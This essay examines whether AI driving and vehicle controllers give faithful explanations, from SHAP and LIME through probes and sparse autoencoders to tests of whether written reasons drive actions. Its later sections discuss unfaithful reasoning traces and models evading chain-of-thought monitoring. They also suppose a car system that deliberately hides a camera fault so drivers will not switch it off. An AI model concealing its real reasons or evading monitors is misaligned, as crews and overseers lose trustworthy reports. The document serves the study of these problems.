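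Reasons are much easier to read out of small controllers. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) trained a speed controller for a simulated car that takes eight numbers as input, such as the car's speed and the distance to the next traffic light. Computing its exact Shapley values would take 256 runs of a network with fewer than 20,000 weights, which an ordinary computer can finish in well under a second.

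For larger models, engineers estimate the values without trying every set of inputs, most often with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). A model can't usually run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with typical values from a background dataset. This can create combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a radar reporting an average distance while the camera shows a lorry 20 metres ahead. The attribution then depends partly on how the model behaves in an impossible scene and partly on which background data the engineer chose. For models made of decision trees, a variant called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to avoid the exponential growth in computation.

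LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is the main alternative to SHAP. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The coefficients of this sum are the explanation. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. Each has a weight of exp(−d²/σ²), where d is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The computing time depends on how many copies the engineer chooses. Running 1,000 copies one after another takes 29 seconds, which is far too slow for a road hazard and would use between a third and a half of the time the crew of Air France 447 had. Running copies in parallel shortens this. A weighted sum also poorly approximates a model whose output bends sharply near the input, as it may at the boundary between "brake" and "don't brake".

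In *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection*, Narayan and Martin at the University of Maryland tested both methods on faults whose cause they knew. They simulated a spacecraft with six thrusters and three reaction wheels, spinning wheels that turn the craft. In each faulty flight they weakened either one wheel or the two opposed thrusters on one axis. They used a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to detect the fault from the telemetry. LIME and SHAP then ranked the measurements behind each correct detection, and the researchers checked whether those connected with the weakened part ranked highest. They ran 1,000 test flights for each scenario.

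In the simplest scenario, where the craft only had to hold its orientation, LIME ranked a relevant measurement first 45% of the time and SHAP 41%. In an approach to another spacecraft from a fixed starting point, the figures were 36% and 49%. When the starting point varied, they fell to 27% and 32%, though LIME still placed a relevant measurement in the top three in 60% of those cases and SHAP in 64%. Both methods did worse on subtle faults and when the telemetry included more irrelevant measurements.

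Narayan and Martin regard this as a sign that both methods are viable for spacecraft, but the figures are less encouraging for a crew. In the hardest scenario, an astronaut who started with the top-ranked measurement would have had the wrong one about two times in three. The test was also easier than a real emergency, because the researchers discarded false alarms before generating explanations and averaged the explanations over all the detections in a flight.

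The scores don't quite measure whether the explanations were faithful, either. If the random forest detected a thruster fault from an irrelevant measurement, a faithful explanation would name that measurement and score lower for it. SHAP's scores rose and fell with the random forest's accuracy, which suggests that some of SHAP's "errors" accurately described a bad detector. This distinction matters to an astronaut deciding whether to trust the detector, but not to one looking for the faulty thrusters. Because the detector was a random forest, the test provides no direct evidence about neural networks.

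### The smallest change that would have altered the action

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change in the inputs that would have led to a different action. "There would have been no warning if the approach had been six knots slower" is an example. The method takes the model f, the actual input x, the alternative action and a rule d for measuring how big a change is. It then looks for

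the x′ that makes d(x, x′) as small as possible, subject to f(x′) being the alternative action.

Suppose a car brakes whenever it is less than two seconds from a collision. It is 30 metres behind a lorry and closing at 20 metres per second, which leaves 1.5 seconds, so it brakes. It would not have braked if the gap had been 40 metres or the closing speed 15 metres per second. Which of these changes is smaller depends on how many metres of distance an engineer treats as equal to one metre per second of speed. If the smaller change is given to the driver as the reason, the engineer's choice determines whether that reason is "you were too close" or "you were too fast".

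A neural network has no two-second rule to solve for, so a program has to search for an input that would change the output. It starts with the actual input and repeatedly nudges it in the direction that most changes the output, using the same calculus that training uses to adjust weights. Each nudge takes about as long as three plain runs. A search of 100 nudges would take about 9 seconds on the driving model above, which is acceptable for a diversion and possibly for an aircraft upset, but too slow to be useful for an obstacle on the road.

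For camera images, the smallest change that alters a network's output is often meaningless, such as a faint speckle that no person would notice. An explanation like "the car would not have braked if these 300 pixels had been slightly greener" doesn't help anyone. The program has to consider only realistic changes, such as removing a pedestrian from the scene, which requires a second model that can produce convincing images. This slows the search and makes the explanation depend on the second model too.

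Counterfactuals work best when the inputs are a few quantities that people already have names for. Embraer's runway overrun warning system is a good candidate because it uses a handful of such quantities. A pilot can change the aircraft's speed but not the runway's length, so a program can limit its search to changes the crew could still make. The explanation then also serves as advice, but only on how to change the model's output. If the network underestimates the effect of standing water, an approach six knots slower will silence the warning without making the landing safe.

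A counterfactual is easier to check than a LIME or SHAP attribution, because anyone with access to the network can feed in the altered input and see whether the action changes.

### Models built to be readable

Engineers can avoid much of this work by choosing a model that people can read. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. A tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 endings, but any one decision follows a single path of at most ten answers, such as "cabin altitude above 15,000 feet: yes; rising: yes; masks on: no". This path explains the decision and takes no extra computation, because the computer has to follow it anyway.

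A random forest is made of decision trees, but nobody can follow hundreds of them voting at once, so Narayan and Martin needed LIME and SHAP to explain theirs. Trees also handle images badly, because the brightness of one pixel gives almost no information about the scene. Engineers sometimes train a tree to imitate a neural network. If the tree then controls the vehicle, its path explains the action, but if the network stays in control, the tree explains only what a different model would have done.

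A concept bottleneck splits an image model into two parts. The first is an ordinary neural network that turns the picture into scores for concepts chosen by people, such as "pedestrian at the kerb" or "red light". The second is a simple model that uses only those scores to make the decision. A driver told "braking: pedestrian at the kerb, 0.93" could check this by looking through the windscreen. The method is unusually well suited to an audit because the driver has evidence independent of the system. The scores are available as soon as the network has run, so reporting them adds no computing delay.

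The first part remains unreadable, so the driver can see that the model has detected a pedestrian but not why. The second part also can't react to anything missing from the list of concepts. If the list doesn't include "sofa on the road", the model must either ignore the sofa or classify it as the closest concept on the list. Braoui and colleagues similarly criticise a concept-bottleneck driving model, published by Echterhoff and colleagues in 2024, for depending on predefined concepts.

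The best comparison on a driving model gives mixed evidence for the common assumption that readable models perform worse, though it tests something milder than a true bottleneck. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* compared models trained to predict a path directly with models trained to name a manoeuvre, such as a type of braking or steering, before predicting the path. Each model made six predictions, and the error was the average distance between the best one and the path the car actually took over the next six seconds. For a model with 0.5 billion weights and no route information, naming the manoeuvre slightly increased the error, from 0.971 to 0.988 metres. It slightly reduced the error when the model knew the route (from 0.834 to 0.821) and clearly reduced it for a model with 3 billion weights (from 0.976 to 0.927).

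So the effect of a readable step on performance varies, and sometimes the step helps. But these models could still use the images directly when they predicted the path, so naming a manoeuvre discarded no information. A strict bottleneck does discard information, and how much this harms performance probably depends on how well the list of concepts covers the situations the vehicle meets. Good coverage is hard to establish for emergencies, which by their nature include things that nobody listed.

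### Driving models that write their reasons

Vision-language-action models turn images and instructions into control commands. They have a language model at their core, so they can also produce text, and some write a reasoning trace before they act. In *Alpamayo-R1*, the model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, then writes what it will do and why, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. One trace describes the car as "nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers". A separate component then produces accelerations and curves for about the next six seconds by refining random numbers in five steps.

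This component has access to the language model's internal record of both the images and the trace, so the text can influence the path. But the path doesn't have to follow the text, and it takes a separate test to show whether a written reason caused the action. The model learned to write its traces from 700,000 video clips of recorded drives, which people and software had labelled after the fact with a decision and its causes.

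Writing the reasons seems to improve the driving. On difficult scenes, the small model's error was 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 metres for a model trained to predict only the path. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road 11% of the time instead of 17%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error. NVIDIA drove a test car through city streets with the model and reports that nobody had to intervene. All of these results come from NVIDIA, which makes the model.

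Writing the reasons takes most of the computing time. A run with a 40-token trace takes 99 milliseconds, 70 of them spent on the trace, and the car travels about 2 metres further while the model writes it. This is easily fast enough for any of the emergencies above. But 40 tokens are about 30 English words, which take 12 seconds to say aloud. The model could write about 120 new traces in that time, so a person or a program has to choose which ones the driver hears.

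A newer version, Alpamayo 1.5, is slower. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, measured 1,342 milliseconds for this model of about 11 billion weights, including 27 milliseconds for each token. Removing 39% of the weights cut the total to 978 milliseconds but made the paths slightly less accurate. The timings for the older and newer versions are not directly comparable, since speed also depends on the processor and the software that runs the model. They do show that a method that runs in real time on one installation may not do so on another. The driver who sees an obstacle at 100 metres has 1.2 seconds to start braking. At 1,342 milliseconds, the model would be too slow to meet that deadline, let alone explain anything, unless the car had a faster emergency brake.

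### Language models that narrate from outside

A separate language model can also describe a controller's behaviour in words. A framework published by Braoui and colleagues in June 2026 does this for passengers in a simulated taxi. Two small neural networks control the car's speed, one trained for fast driving and one for comfort. Three copies of GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, handle the conversation. The first turns a spoken request into "drive faster", "drive more carefully" or "stop". The second decides whether the car's action conflicts with the request. If it does, the third writes a short explanation in a friendly tone.

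The narrator receives the passenger's request, a description of the car's latest action, and a summary of its surroundings within 50 metres. It has no access to the controller's weights or to any of the numbers inside it. If engineers replaced the controller with a different one that slowed the car at the same moment, the narrator would receive the same inputs and have no basis for changing its explanation. Its explanation is therefore an informed guess, much like a passenger's guess about why the driver braked.

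The guess will often be right, because most braking near a red light has the obvious cause. But in one explanation that the researchers present as a success, the car speeds up to "smoothly merge with traffic ahead". The simulated road has one lane in each direction and the controller cannot steer, so the car had nowhere to merge. The narrator apparently supplied a reason that is common on real roads.

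The researchers tested the first module on 33 requests and it got 32 right. The one error was serious, because the module mistook a request to stop for a request to drive comfortably. They judged the explanations only by reading examples. One example takes 28 words to explain that the car is slowing for a traffic light. Saying it takes about 11 seconds, in which the car travels 50 metres at the fast controller's average speed, and the narrator has no information beyond that distance. GPT-4.1-mini runs on OpenAI's servers, so a ship or aircraft that used it would need a working data link during the emergency.

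A narrator still has practical advantages. It can work with any controller, including one whose maker keeps the weights secret, and it can't make the driving worse, because the controller never receives its text. A good guess may be enough for a passenger who only wants to know that the car has noticed the traffic light. But a crew member auditing the controller needs evidence about the controller itself, and the narrator has only the kind of evidence the crew member could get by looking at the speedometer and out of the window.

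### Probes: testing what a network has worked out

The remaining methods examine a network's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next as it runs. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the activations, such as whether the car is about to turn left. Researchers train it on activations recorded in thousands of situations where they know the fact. If the probe also succeeds in new situations, the activations at that point in the network's calculation contain information about the fact.

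*Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (Babu, Coors and colleagues, 2026) applied probes to ORION, a vision-language-action model that drives in simulation. ORION encodes its entire plan as a list of 4,096 numbers, which another component turns into a path. The researchers tested whether a probe could identify which of six navigation commands applied by reading this list after each of the language model's 32 layers. They had never given the language model the command, so it could only have inferred it from the scene. The probe's accuracy rose from 16.7%, no better than chance, before the first layer to 97.7% after it. The higher figure may be somewhat inflated, because frames from the same route could appear in both the training and the test data.

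The researchers also fed the list from each layer directly into the component that draws the path. The resulting paths were poor until late in the network, and the error was lowest, at 2.11 metres, after the last layer. The model had information about where it was going almost from the first layer, but not yet in a form this component could use. A probe can therefore correctly detect information in a network without showing what the network is acting on.

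Running a probe takes very little computation. This one needs about 25,000 multiplications, while the language model needs billions. A car could display "preparing to turn left" before it moved, and a driver who knew the route could object in time. But a probe detects only what its designers trained it to detect, and an unexpected failure is likely to involve a fact for which nobody built a probe.

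Kim and colleagues examined Alpamayo 1.5 differently, by estimating how much worse the written reasons would become without each small part of the network, and separately how much worse the path would become. In the first 22 or so of the model's 36 layers, mostly the same parts mattered for both. In the later layers, the two rankings diverged. When the researchers kept the parts that mattered most for the text, path errors nearly doubled, from 0.842 to 1.584 metres. When they kept the parts that mattered most for the path, the path was much more accurate, but the model's score on questions about road scenes fell from 73.2 to 37.0, about what it would get by always answering "yes". The writing and the driving evidently rely on much of the same processing of the scene, and then on partly separate processing in the later layers.

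### Sparse autoencoders: finding features nobody asked for

Individual activations rarely correspond to anything a person could name. A network has to keep track of more things than a layer has numbers, so it spreads each of them over many numbers and each number takes part in many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. It expands a list of activations x into a longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from the few that are not:

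f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = c + Σ fᵢuᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each uᵢ is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature. W, b, c and the patterns are learned. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the balance. Researchers don't have to decide in advance what the features should represent. Afterwards, they look at the situations in which a feature is active and try to name it. To test whether the network uses the feature, they can hold it at a high value while the network runs and see whether the behaviour changes as they would expect from its name.

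Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used this to build a working alarm for robot arms. They listed possible names in advance, assigned them to features by a fixed rule, and kept a name only if it still fitted the feature in new recordings. In OpenVLA, one of three vision-language-action models they tested, they held single features at high values and checked the arm's motion. For 12 of 14 named motions, the arm moved in the named way in at least 92% of steps, compared with at most 25% before.

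The alarm tracks how the named features switch on and off, and sounds when the pattern looks like earlier failures. It is a simple weighted sum, so the researchers can calculate exactly how much each feature contributed. Suppose a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. Someone watching can't tell whether the model misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too soon. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, the model correctly represented the gripper as not yet near the bowl, and the error was closing it too soon. On one of the models, this readable alarm separated failures from successes about as well as an alarm that used the raw activations, with half as many false alarms.

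Training an autoencoder and naming its features takes a lot of work beforehand, but running it takes little computation. For a list of 4,096 activations and eight times as many features, it needs about 134 million multiplications, roughly 2% of what a 7-billion-weight model performs for each token. Its output can be a two-word label, which a person can read far faster than a sentence. The computing time, at least, is short enough even for the road hazard.

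The harder problem for a vehicle is the training data. Ahmed and colleagues fitted their alarm to recordings of failed attempts, and researchers can safely let a robot arm drop a bowl many times. For aircraft and cars, the recorded failures would have to come mostly from simulations, which may not include the failures that most need explaining.

Researchers disagree about how often clean features exist in models that control machines. According to Ahmed and colleagues, an earlier study by Swann and colleagues found that most features in such models had memorised particular scenes. At most one in ten was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in 200. Ahmed's group attributes this to Swann's method, which averaged the activations for all the tokens in a frame before training the autoencoder. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) offers some support,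 citing a finding by Grant and colleagues that tokens must be handled separately to preserve the model's actions. But it also warns against assuming perfectly clean features, since a robot can complete a task without a general understanding of it. If that is right, some failures will have no readable cause, however good the autoencoder is.

Work on cars has begun. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to the planning part of a driving model, to see whether features match the car's motion or things in the image and whether altering the features changes the driving. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) describes a nested autoencoder for driving models, in which a small group of features captures the general pattern and larger groups add detail. A crew display could use this hierarchy to show the broad reason first. But the alarm with tested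 names comes from work on robot arms, and picking up a bowl is a much narrower task than driving through a city.

### Unspoken words in chat models

In the most ambitious recent work of this kind, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) searched Anthropic's Claude chat models for concepts that a model is ready to put into words but may never mention. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words the model produces then or later. The researchers average this effect over 1,000 texts so that it reflects a general tendency rather than the context of one sentence. The lens can then turn the activations at a given moment into a ranked list of words.

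When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. While it did so, the lens picked up "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens also picked up "secretly" and "trick". An auditor would most want this kind of information because it was not in the model's answer.

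The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It also covers only a small part of what goes on in the model. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked the patterns the lens finds, which they call the J-space, Claude could still converse normally and recall simple facts, but its complex reasoning got worse.

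Engineers could in principle build the same lens for a driving model that has a language model at its core, such as Alpamayo. Each reading would need a few hundred million multiplications, so it would be fast enough. But a driving model may not need a J-space for steering, just as a language model doesn't need one for grammar. In that case the lens might help explain a slow decision, such as whether to wait behind a stopped lorry or go around it, but reveal nothing about a sudden swerve.

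## Is the reason the system gives the real one?

A driving model may write "slowing for the pedestrian on the crossing" when a pedestrian is in plain view, even if the car would have slowed anyway, perhaps because the model slows at every crossing. The driver can check that the explanation fits the scene, but not that the pedestrian caused the braking. To test that, someone has to change the model's input, for example by removing the pedestrian, and see whether the car still slows.

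### Two tests of a stated reason

Researchers can edit the model's text before it chooses a path, keeping the scene the same, to see whether the text affects the decision. They can also remove the object that the text names and run the model again to see whether the object affects the decision. A faithful explanation only has to name the causes of the decision, so it can be faithful even if the text isn't one of them. Someone who touches a hot stove may pull back and say "hot", but saying the word didn't make them pull back. Similarly, a pedestrian could separately cause the model to brake and to write that it is braking for a pedestrian, and the explanation would still be true.

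Results from editing the text are also harder to interpret. If researchers replace "stop for the pedestrian" with "the road is clear" while the cameras still show the pedestrian, a good driving model should keep braking. So if a model keeps braking, its text may have no effect on its driving, or it may correctly be giving the camera images more weight than the text.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, define the removal test precisely. Let S be the car's speed, acceleration and change of heading at a given moment. An object X is an active cause if

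S(scene) ≠ S(scene without X)

when X is absent for the whole of the preceding two seconds. An object is "dormant" if it makes no difference now but could within half a second, like a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. Dormant objects make very plausible false reasons.

### A pedestrian who makes no difference

Suppose a car brakes at 3 metres per second squared as it approaches a crossing with a red light, and the model driving it writes "braking for the pedestrian". Engineers erase the pedestrian from every frame of the recording, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again. It brakes just as hard. The stated reason has failed the test, but the engineers need more runs to interpret the result. The table gives the braking for four imaginary models.

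| Scene | Pedestrian is the cause | Either is enough | Light is the cause | Neither matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and red light | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Red light only | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Pedestrian only | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If the car still brakes after the pedestrian is erased, that rules out only the first model. In the second, the pedestrian and the light are each enough to stop the car, so removing either one changes nothing. The explanation "Braking for the pedestrian" is incomplete for the second model and false for the third. The fourth would brake at an empty crossing under a green light, perhaps because the drivers in its training data usually slowed there. Telling the models apart requires testing every combination of factors, which takes four runs for two factors and 1,024 for ten. The same growth makes exact Shapley values impractical.

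In a similar case with a real automated vehicle, it was the driver who gave the wrong reason. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) describes a car that reliably stopped beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but a readout of the planner's concepts showed "approaching stopped vehicle" peaking shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the concept peaked again and the car stopped in the same place, so the cone was not the cause. This result supports the explanation that the car was stopping for a vehicle that didn't exist, but does not prove it, because something else at that spot could have produced both the peak and the stop. To settle that, the researchers would have had to suppress the concept and see whether the car still stopped.

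Driving models can pass removal tests. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) describes a network that learned by imitating human drivers. The network behaved correctly in all 20 simulated scenarios run with and without stop signs, and in all 20 run with and without other vehicles. It produced no written reasons, though, so there was no text to compare with its driving.

### Erasing what the model named

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran the removal test on driving models that do write reasons. They recorded which object each model named, erased it from the camera images and had the model write a new reason and plan a new path. They prepared 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. A leftover shadow or brake-light glow could reveal the erased object, so they used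 an editing tool that removes these too and discarded cases where traces remained.

In the new text, the models never treated the erased object as still there. This is good evidence that their mentions of objects depend on the images. The planned paths did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 had written that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left of its lane. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path stayed roughly the same. The researchers give no rate for such mismatches, so they may be common or rare.

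AutoVLA's original path ended on the side its text stated in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset and 66 of 74 from another. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance. Part of the gap may come from the measure, which uses only the path's endpoint. A car that nudges right around a barrier and returns to its lane can end up on either side of the line it started on. AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended 7 metres apart, which suggests that many of them were turns. Even so, a driver who read "nudge left" on an Alpamayo display would have learned almost nothing about where the car would be a few seconds later.

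The same researchers also edited the text and measured how far each edit moved the path, beyond the movement caused by rewording alone. Changing the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's text moved its path by 0.64 metres on average, whereas blanking its cameras moved it by 3.28 metres. The effect of changing the decision is modest but real, and a switch from a left nudge to a right one should not move a car very far anyway. For ORION, the simulated driver from the probing experiment above, changing the decision in the text had no more effect than rewording it. Replacing ORION's whole text with rows of full stops moved the path by about 0.2 metres. ORION evidently needs some text in that position, but the content of that text hardly matters.

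*ReactBench-AD* (2026) reverses the removal test by inserting hazards, such as a crossing pedestrian, into the car's path. Replacing the model's own reasoning with an instruction to stop immediately raised the share of collision-free plans by 6.9 to 15.3 percentage points, but Alpamayo 1.5 still planned a collision in more than half of the samples. For its successor, Alpamayo 2, no change to the text made a difference of more than 2.6 points. A display could therefore show "stopping now" while the car kept driving towards the pedestrian.

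### The reasoning–planning disconnect

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) proposed a general explanation for such mismatches. They suspected that driving models plan mostly from a few numbers about the car's own motion and write their reasoning as a by-product. To test this, they trained versions of a 7-billion-weight model on about 50,000 recorded driving situations and withheld different information from each. The "motion data" in the table are the car's current state, its recent path and its route, given as text. The score rates the planned path over three seconds, and higher is better.

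| What the model had | Planning score |
|---|---|
| Images, motion data and written reasoning | 92.56 |
| Images and motion data, no reasoning | 92.58 |
| Motion data only | 92.92 |
| Images and written reasoning, no motion data | 54.56 |

The model without visual input drove as well as the others. When the researchers replaced the decision in the full model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, its score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39.

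In a more telling test, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, but did not change the images. In every output they inspected from one version of the model, the text still gave correct reasoning from the images, while the planned path followed the false history. For example, the text would justify a left turn while the path went right. An onboard display of that text would have shown the crew a sensible reason for a turn the car was not making.

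The model's training data helps to explain this. GPT-4.1, a general language model, wrote the training examples after seeing the path the human driver took. The researchers told it to explain that path as if predicting it, so the driving model learned to produce good justifications for paths that were already settled. Alpamayo's training labels were also produced after the fact. A model can learn to rationalise from such data without any intention to mislead.

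But Song and colleagues' scores don't show that reasoning is useless in an emergency. Most cars carry on much as before over three seconds, so speed and recent motion predict their paths very well. The researchers themselves take the blind model's success as a sign of weak benchmarks. In a crisis, recent motion no longer predicts the path well, and tests made up mostly of ordinary driving provide little evidence of what the model would use instead.

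A comparison across models by Chembu and colleagues supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. They asked 13 models questions about causes in road scenes, such as whether the car would have proceeded if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, against 45.8% for guessing. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with the error in the models' paths (r = −0.1). But with only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so the comparison could have missed a fairly strong relationship. Chembu and colleagues also replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with contradictory text and found no change in its path, but only in a single scene. Manalu and colleagues found a modest effect over hundreds of scenes, which is the better estimate.

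### CARE-Drive and the causes of a decision

Extra reasoning can change what a model does even when the content of that reasoning isn't the cause. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that when driving models reasoned about what might have happened otherwise, their choices became more cautious and their explanations more varied. This makes a prominent experiment on whether reasons influence driving decisions harder to interpret.

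In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a simulated road scene with a cyclist ahead and a double solid line that made overtaking illegal. The model had to choose between overtaking and staying behind. Most of the automated-vehicle experts the researchers had consulted earlier recommended overtaking. Given only a description of the scene, the model stayed behind in all 30 runs. The researchers then added to the prompt a list of 13 human considerations, including safety, legality, efficiency and comfort, with principles for weighing them. The model overtook in 20 of 30 runs with this prompt, and in all 30 when the prompt also told it to reason step by step.

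Next they added an oncoming car and varied five things in every combination, with 30 runs of each, which makes 3,600 decisions. They fitted a statistical model to estimate how much each change multiplied the odds of overtaking:

| Change | Odds of overtaking multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Time to collision with the oncoming car: 1.7 to 8.5 seconds | 20 |
| A vehicle waiting behind | 3.8 |
| A passenger in a hurry | 0.42 |
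| Time spent following the cyclist: 12 to 24 seconds | 0.95 (no clear effect) |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.015 |

The abstract says the method assesses whether human reasons "causally influence decision behavior", but the discussion section claims only systematic associations. Both are partly wrong. The researchers controlled the prompt and changed one part of it at a time, so they can fairly say that those changes caused the model to decide differently. They cannot say which of the 13 considerations mattered, because they always added them together. A list that weighs legality against comfort may also work simply as permission to break the rule. A control prompt with equally long but irrelevant text, or with considerations that favoured staying behind, would have helped separate these possibilities.

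The experiment also doesn't show that the reasons in the model's explanations were the real ones. The researchers had required each explanation to admit that overtaking was illegal, and when they checked, every one did. They never edited an explanation or compared the factors it named with the factors that changed the decision, though their data would allow that comparison. If the model often wrote that it was overtaking because it had followed the cyclist for too long, the table would be evidence against that reason, though not conclusive evidence, since an average effect near zero can hide effects in opposite directions.

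The last row of the table is the most worrying for an audit. Limiting the length of the explanation lowered the odds of overtaking by a factor of about 66, a bigger effect than that of the oncoming car. On an empty road the limit made overtaking more common, so it didn't simply make the model cautious. The model's explanations would not mention the limit, even though it was among the strongest causes of the decision. A maker who shortened the messages on a display driven by such a model could accidentally change how it drives. When GPT-4.1 could write freely, it also took 17 to 20 seconds to decide, which is too long for most decisions on the road.

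### Evidence from general language models

Most research on whether reasoning traces are faithful uses chat models that control no vehicle. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes several signs that a trace may be unfaithful, such as a model arguing for the same answer to two questions that logically need opposite ones, or changing its answer to suit a hint in the prompt. Models trained to reason at length before answering produce more faithful traces, but not entirely faithful ones. Other researchers edit the trace, as in the driving tests. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study of Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers cut traces short, reworded them or inserted mistakes.

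*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Chen, Benton and colleagues, reached the conclusion in its title. Manalu and colleagues class it with studies that alter a cue in the input and check whether the explanation reflects the change. If a hint changes the answer but doesn't appear in the reasoning trace, the trace has left out a cause. The equivalent in a car would be a model that slows down because of the car's recent speed but gives only a pedestrian as the reason. The rest of the trace may still be true, but a crew reading it would not know that anything was missing.

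A trace can leave things out and still reveal a problem, so researchers distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a person or program can detect misbehaviour by reading the trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, calls monitorability "a new and fragile opportunity". *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the opportunity exists because today's models reason in ordinary language, which people can read, and that it is fragile because a change in training or model design could end that.

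OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a general language model released in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor through its trace than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in the trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed models to evade this kind of monitoring, which they can sometimes do. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions, but a model that misbehaves less often can still be harder to catch when it does.

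Astra also uses looped Transformers, a design that runs data through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word, so more of the reasoning can happen outside the text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other developers copying the technique and taking it further. Vehicle makers have a reason to be interested, because writing the trace takes up most of Alpamayo-R1's computing time, and moving the reasoning out of words could make reactions much faster.

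### Error, rationalisation and concealment

Suppose a car brakes sharply on an empty road and the display reads "braking for pedestrian". This could happen in three different ways.

The network may have misclassified a shadow as a person and braked because of it. In that case, the explanation gives the real reason for braking, and only the detection is wrong. The phantom vehicle beside the traffic cone was probably an error of this kind.

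The stated reason could be a rationalisation. The car may have braked because of a pattern in its recent motion, while the model wrote the reason that usually accompanies braking at such a place. The mirrored-history test produced mismatches like this.

The system could also be deliberately concealing its real reason. For a machine, "deliberately" can mean that it has the relevant information, would report it in other circumstances, and withholds it because doing so serves an outcome its training favoured. Suppose a car's system has detected that a camera is failing, and training has rewarded it for keeping drivers from switching the system off. Giving "Braking for pedestrian" as the reason would then hide the fault.

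In all three cases, the driver sees the same words, feels the same braking and looks out at the same empty road. Taking over is probably right each time, but the driver should draw different conclusions afterwards. After an honest error, the explanations are still useful and the driver should distrust the detector. After a rationalisation, the driver should stop relying on the explanations. After concealment, the system's other reports are suspect too, including any report that it is working normally. A driver can't run the tests that distinguish these cases while on the road. Engineers can separate error from rationalisation by erasing the shadow and running the model again. To establish concealment, they would also need evidence that the system held the information, perhaps from a probe, and that it reported the fault when it had nothing to gain by hiding it.

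In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship, predicts that a part of the ship's antenna system will fail. The astronauts fetch the part, test it and find nothing wrong. Mission Control then reports that an identical computer on Earth has found HAL to be mistaken, and HAL blames human error. An audit needs evidence that HAL does not control, and the second computer provides some, but it shows only that the two machines disagree. HAL could have a fault, be working from different information or be lying, and the astronauts have to decide what to do before they know which. HAL is in fact hiding the true purpose of the mission, on human orders.

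None of the accident reports and driving studies discussed here documents deliberate concealment by an AI in a crewed vehicle. Boeing, not the software, was silent about MCAS. The lack of documented cases is only weak reassurance, because concealment would look like an ordinary error unless investigators tested for it. The driving experiments have shown that a system's text can fail to match its actions even without concealment, so a crew has good reason to doubt its explanations.

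### When an imperfect trace is still useful

Defenders of reasoning traces reply that a trace doesn't have to be perfect to catch faults. This is most convincing for hard problems. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cites earlier work showing that a model can't do a sufficiently difficult task without writing out intermediate steps, so the trace has to contain much of the real reasoning. This could apply to choosing between diversion airports or diagnosing several related faults. It is unlikely to apply to braking or steering, which a network can do without writing anything.

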